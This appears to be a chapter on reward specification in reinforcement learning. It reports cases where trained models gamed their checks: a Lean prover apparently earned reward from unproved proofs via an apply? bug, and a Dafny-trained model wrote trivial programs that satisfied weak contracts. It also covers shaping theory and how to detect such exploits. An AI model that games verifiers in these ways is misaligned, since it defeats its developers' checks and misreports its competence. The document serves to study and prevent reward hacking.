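A language's own tools can also contain bugs, and a model in training may exploit them. Lean is a proof assistant, which lets people write mathematical theorems and proofs in a form a computer can check. A central part of the program, called the kernel, checks the completed proof, so Lean looks like an unusually trustworthy verifier for training. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two models to write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with seven billion. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

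At least three of the proofs the team presented as successes had never passed the kernel's check. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace this to the `apply?` command, which searches Lean's library for a result that might help with the current step. The command is meant for people still working on a proof, and leaving it in a finished proof has the same effect as writing `sorry`, the keyword that marks a gap.

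Lean normally warns about such gaps. In Lean 4.9.0, the version Ren and colleagues used for their tests, `apply?` could leave a gap without recording an error. If the proof also contained a particular kind of type error, Lean stopped processing the theorem before issuing the warning or sending the theorem to the kernel, and it reported no errors. Lean's developers had fixed the bug by version 4.20.0.

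The kernel never received these proofs, so it did not wrongly accept them. The designed reward was 1 for a proved theorem, so rewarding an unproved one was an implementation bug in the software that handled submissions before the check.

It is less certain that training taught the model to exploit this bug. Two of the three proofs, for problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, came from the smaller model. *LeanTree* (2025) had already identified both as incorrect, and suggests that this model "might have learned" the trick while the larger one did not. That would help explain why the smaller model did better on some problems involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. Both proofs convert ordinary numbers to cardinals just before using `apply?`, and this conversion causes the type error that the bug depends on. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded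 the trick, but it doesn't show how often the model earned reward that way.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports another false success by the smaller model, on a Putnam problem from 1997. The proof tried several legitimate methods and fell back on `apply?` when they failed. It passed a search for the word `sorry`, but it relied on `sorryAx`, the assumption that Lean uses to fill a gap. The paper attributes this to the same bug. However, if Lean had abandoned the theorem before the kernel checked it, there would be no recorded assumptions to inspect. The software may instead have accepted the proof because it searched the text without checking which assumptions the proof relied on.

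Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version of Lean and checking the list of assumptions behind each theorem. They also warn about `native_decide`, a command that accepts the result of running compiled code. A proof that uses it relies on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and people have already used compiler bugs to prove false statements. LeanTree's developers took a simpler precaution and banned `apply?` by default.

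### Misreading an unfamiliar notation

Weaker languages also have a human cost, because few programmers know them well. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for statements about how events unfold over time, and software can translate some LTL formulas into reward machines. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x is true now and always will be |
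| F(x) | x is true now or at some later time |
| X(x) | x is true at the next step |
| x U y | y is eventually true, and x is true until then |

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand it. Two of the authors had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience had pointed it out. The team asked students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate English sentences into formulas and formulas into English:

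| Participants | Wrong formulas | Wrong English translations |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and reward designers have to write them. The most common mistake was to leave out G. For the coffee robot, the rule "whenever the robot has coffee, it must not break a decoration" is G(coffee → not broken). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step, when the robot has no coffee, so every run satisfies it, even one in which the robot collects the coffee and then breaks every decoration. The designer had the right rule in mind, so this is an implementation bug.

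Many participants also misunderstood U, thinking that "x until y" would be true if x lasted forever and y never happened. About half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 made this mistake when they translated formulas into English. A reviewer with this misunderstanding could approve a reward formula that doesn't match the design.

Even specialists can misread a formula. Greenman and colleagues say that G(red) U (not red), which some participants wrote about a red light, is impossible to satisfy. But by the usual definition, any run that begins with the light off satisfies it, because "not red" is already true and there is no earlier step at which G(red) has to hold.

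These error rates probably overstate how often people misuse LTL in practice. The team chose questions that had caused confusion in an earlier round, and some answers marked wrong were correct under another reasonable reading of the English. Participants didn't write the same rules in Python, so the study doesn't show that people make more mistakes in LTL than in an ordinary programming language.

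Familiar symbols can mislead too. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A reward of 100 minus the number of steps would therefore be 0 for a run of 120 steps, not −20, and the agent would have no reason to prefer 120 steps to 200. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a tool that flags such subtractions unless it can prove that the result won't be negative.

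Software can also help people notice that they have misread a formula. Greenman and colleagues think participants might have avoided some errors if the questions had asked for one sequence of events that satisfied the formula and one that didn't. A tool can search for both in LTL. If someone writing the coffee rule leaves out the G and asks for a sequence that starts without coffee and breaks the rule, the tool will report that there is none.

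## What the choice of language can do about specification errors

The sorting team's first rule, "the output is in ascending order", rewards an empty list whether somebody writes it in Python or as a reward machine. But a weaker language can do more than help a programmer follow a rule. It can also affect whether the rule is a good one, because some restrictions on language prevent particular kinds of specification error and others can cause them.

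### An argument that the language makes no difference

The case against expecting any help from the language has three premises:

1. The text of a reward doesn't contain the designer's intention.
2. A language that can express the right reward for a task can also express wrong ones.
3. A checking tool can only compare one text with another.

A table that rewards a robot for breaking decorations would be a mistake in an office but might be right for a demolition firm. The table doesn't show which customer its author had in mind, so a language that serves both has to allow it. As with the coffee machine's reversed sign, comparing two versions won't expose a mistake they share.

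No useful language can therefore rule out every specification error, though it may still rule out some. A tool can't recognise a specification error from the reward's text alone, but it can work out which behaviour earns the reward and show it to the designer, who can compare it with what they intended.

### Valid proofs of useless programs

An experiment with formal verification shows that an accurate checker helps little when the rule is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language that lets programs include contracts. A contract's `requires` clauses state what must be true of the inputs, and its `ensures` clauses state what must be true of the result. Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract for every permitted input, whereas tests cover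 only some inputs.

Each problem had an English description, a contract and an empty method for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 problems for training and 265 for validation. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each training problem. An answer earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it altered the contract's clauses or used certain commands that let a program skip the proof.

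The average reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan's abstract describes this as "verified reward" rising from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the average includes partial credit for programs that only compiled. The share of verified programs at the peak was therefore between 53.4% and 58.1%.

Tan then read the model's logged answers to five validation problems and found that they had become short and repetitive. In a problem about packing cowbells, the contract's only condition on the result was `ensures result >= 0`. The model wrote a program that returned 0 for every input, and Dafny correctly verified it.

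In a problem about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal the output of a helper function. The file included the code for that function, which computes ab − a − b + 1, and the model called it. The contract specified the right area for every valid farm, so the program would satisfy anyone who only needed the answer. It counts as an exploit because Tan wanted to train the model to work out algorithms for itself, and this contract let the model skip that step.

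Five problems are too few to show how often the model exploited weak contracts. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden command. The cowbell and farm programs would not count towards this rate, because they left their contracts alone and the fault was in the contracts themselves.

To remove such problems, Tan had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Of these, 1,149 passed. Among the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection of programming exercises that the original problems came from, 196 passed. The filter also removed tasks that were too easy, so the number of rejected tasks is not an estimate of how many contracts were faulty.

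Stricter contracts made training harder. On the filtered tasks, the average validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. As with Arunkumar and colleagues' outcome-only verifier, the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers earn the same reward. If each answer independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is one half but under 8% when p is 1%. A team that corrects a weak specification may therefore also need easier problems or a stronger model. Tan's later run used a model with 30 billion parameters, allowed it up to four attempts, and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. It ended with 31.1% of validation problems verified, but it changed too many things at once to tell which of them helped.

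A more expressive language wouldn't have prevented the specification error in the cowbell problem, because Dafny can already express much stronger conditions than "the result is not negative". To prevent the error, somebody had to notice that a condition was missing.

### Extra rewards that can't pay for circling

Restricting shaping rewards to potential-based ones prevents one kind of specification error. Designers who add shaping rewards often assume that an agent will collect each one only once on its way to the goal, but OpenAI's racing boat collected the same rewards repeatedly.

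*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, so a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back earns 1 point, so without discounting or a time limit, an agent can earn more by repeating these two steps than by reaching the goal.

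This also happened in a more realistic simulation. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The repair, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, is to charge the agent for losing progress. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

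F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, with γ = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 at each position, a step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3. A trip forward and back now loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, its extra reward adds up to

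[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the route is a loop, s_T = s₀ and the total is −(1 − γᵀ)Φ(s₀). This is zero without discounting. With discounting, it is negative if Φ(s₀) is positive.

If the potential is negative, however, the agent earns extra reward from a discounted loop. For a four-step loop from a state with a potential of −10 and a discount of 0.95, it earns 10 × (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 1.85 points. Circling doesn't raise the agent's total, because these points are part of a fixed sum that it has collected early. If the run goes on forever with bounded potentials, or ends in a state with a potential of 0, the extra reward for the whole run is −Φ(s₀), or 10 points here, whichever route the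 agent takes. After the loop, about 8.15 of those points are left.

The extra reward thus changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If a time limit cuts runs short, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every run to end eventually.

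This form also makes the size of the extra rewards less critical. Multiplying every potential by ten gives another set of potentials, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten can easily make it more attractive than the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested both kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and reported that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, although they sped up learning only marginally.

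According to course slides from Brown University (2024), for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment where an agent can exploit it. A designer who knows the environment well may still use ordinary bonuses safely, for example if the agent can collect each one only once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) goes further than the 1999 theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

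A language could enforce the restriction by requiring the designer to supply a main reward and a potential, and then computing F itself. Nobody could then write guidance that rewards circling, even by mistake. The designer could still put a bad rule in the main reward, as in the case of OpenAI's boat, where the main reward gave points for targets.

### The same shaping with the wrong goal

Reward shaping that doesn't change which policy is optimal will keep a bad policy optimal if the main reward favours it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot to clean a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts clean or covered squares, so covering dirt raises the reward as much as picking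 it up. Osei separately measured the true goal, which was dirt delivered to the bin.

The extra rewards had exactly the potential-based form. The potential was higher when the robot was close to dirt or, if it was carrying some, close to the bin. After 500 training runs of 40 steps, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. It had covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei's separate tally lists a gain of 2 for this robot, which doesn't fit a room that starts at 20 and ends at 23, but it is clear enough that the robot made no deliveries.

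Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for still carrying some when the run ended. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. This repair changed the rule, and Osei could write it only after identifying how the sensor reward went wrong. Osei also gave this second robot recorded examples of honest cleaning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

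### Inspecting what a reward pays for

A reward's consequences often make a mistake obvious, even though its text can't show what the designer intended. For a simple reward machine, a tool can search for the shortest sequence of events that earns the full reward. The sorting machine gives the reward if the list ends without a drop, so the shortest sequence is a single event, the end of the list, which corresponds to an empty output. The designer only has to recognise that an empty list shouldn't earn anything, not think of it in advance.

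A similar check would have caught the cowbell contract. Before training, Tan could have run the verifier on a program that always returns 0 for each of the 883 problems. The training run made roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier, so 883 more would have added very little. This check wouldn't have caught the farm problem, where the answer varies with the input, but a tool could also try calling each helper function. A contract that accepts such a program isn't always wrong, since some problems are that simple. A person would still have to review the cases the tool finds.

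Tools can also search for loops that earn reward repeatedly. Suppose the designer of the coffee robot adds a bonus of 0.2 for collecting coffee, and a row that returns the machine to "No coffee" when the robot puts the cup down. A search of the table will then find a loop in which the robot collects coffee, puts it down and collects it again, earning 0.2 each time.

Whether the loop is worth more than delivering the coffee depends on the office. Suppose delivery takes eight steps after the robot collects the coffee, and the discount is 0.95. Collecting and delivering is worth 0.2 + 0.95⁸, or 0.86. If the loop takes n steps, repeating it forever is worth

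0.2 / (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

This comes to 2.05 for a two-step loop and 0.31 for a 20-step loop. Circling beats delivery if the loop takes five steps or fewer. The table doesn't record how long anything takes, so the tool can only warn the designer that the loop exists. The designer may also want a loop, for example in a robot that patrols a building.

Some checks involve running policies instead of analysing the reward. Before training any robot, Osei wrote two simple policies, one that covered dirt and one that carried it to the bin, and ran both in 20 random rooms. The first scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered no dirt, while the second scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average. The reward clearly didn't favour honest cleaning, and the test could show this because Osei had already thought of covering dirt with the rug.

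These methods need very different amounts of information about the environment:

| Method | What it can prevent or reveal | What the designer must know about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Guidance that pays for circling | Which states end a run, but not where each action leads |
| Search for the shortest rewarded sequence | Reward for doing almost nothing | Which events can happen, and in what order |
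| Search for profitable loops | Reward for repeating the same steps | Which events can repeat, and how long they take |
| Trial of hand-written policies | A known exploit that outscores or matches honest work | Enough to build a simulator and think of the exploit |
| Calculation of the best policy | Any behaviour that scores higher than the intended one | The probability of every outcome of every action |

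Only potential-based shaping works without a person judging the result. The others produce an example for the designer to accept or reject, and a designer who misunderstands the task may accept a bad example.

### When a language is too weak for the task

Restricting the language can also cause a specification error by making the right rule impossible to write. For example, a finite-state machine cannot express the repaired sorting rule. A team that insists on a machine that does all the checking itself may go back to the first rule, which rewards the empty list, even though the team knows that rule is incomplete.

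Reinforcement learning usually restricts rewards to an even less expressive form, the *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible runs. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

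One such task is to move around a grid always in the same direction, which can be any of the four. A suitable reward would have to make the policies "always north", "always east", "always south" and "always west" equally good and every other policy worse. But if all four are optimal, every direction is an optimal choice in each square they reach. An agent that goes north from one square and east from the next is therefore also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

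A designer limited to Markov rewards might reward going east instead. The agent would keep to one direction, but it could no longer choose among the four, and it might head east when another direction was safer. If the designer knowingly adopted "go east" as the rule, the result is a specification error that the language helped cause.

A reward machine can solve this problem by storing the agent's first direction and penalising any later change. It needs a starting state, one state for each direction and a final state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later showed how to resolve a counterexample of this type by constructing a richer state.

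Another of their counterexamples matters less in practice. It requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policies produce identical behaviour, so a designer would rarely need to prefer one over the other.

Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards could express some of the tasks but not all, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. Because people don't choose tasks at random, these results are weak evidence of how often real designers run into the limit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks that people are more likely to want, including ones that balance several objectives or avoid risk, and gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward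 can express them.

A designer can sometimes find out before training whether any Markov reward can express a task. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that takes an environment and a task, and either returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the procedure calculates how often each one visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for rewards that rank every acceptable policy above the others.

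The procedure requires an exact description of the environment, which designers seldom have. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. They also found that limiting the reward to a fixed set of values makes a version of the design problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A simpler language can therefore make the right reward harder to find, even if it makes rewards easier to check.

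### How many failures begin with the specification

If specification errors cause most failures, preventing implementation bugs will help only a little. Figures from older kinds of engineering suggest that this could be so. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as percentages, from which the number of incidents follows:

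| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By these figures, flawless design and implementation would have removed the primary cause of only five incidents, and perhaps of some of the seven that followed later changes.

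In 1993, Lutz studied safety-related software errors in two NASA spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo, and also found that they arose most often from requirements. The errors were found during integration and system testing, according to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study.

Neither set of figures transfers easily to rewards. The HSE's sample is small and old. *Out of control* (HSE, 2003) says that its analysis is unchanged from the 1995 edition, but that the findings still apply. The incidents also happened in systems already in use, after testing had presumably removed many coding errors. The errors Lutz studied had survived at least the earlier stages of checking. A new reward function may not have been tested at all, so one would expect simple coding mistakes to make up a larger share of its errors.

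HSE's categories don't match those for reward hacking either. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, a trade article, puts both what a safety system should do and how reliably it should do it under HSE's heading of specification. A control system too unreliable for its job would count as a specification failure, but this has no close equivalent in a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour. HSE also groups "design and implementation" together, although a poor design decision in a reward could be a specification error.

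A rare coding error in factory software may never matter, because nothing there is searching for it. During training, an agent that makes millions of attempts can find the same error in a reward and exploit it repeatedly, so the number of mistakes of each kind doesn't show how much harm each kind will do.

The balance between implementation bugs and specification errors also varies with the type of reward. BenchJack mostly exploited harnesses that trusted the submission. Tan had blocked the obvious ways to bypass Dafny's verifier, and the remaining exploits came from weak or revealing contracts. A team whose grader shares a machine with the submission should probably isolate the two before refining the wording of its rules, while a team that converts thousands of exercises into formal contracts has more to gain from reading a sample of those contracts.
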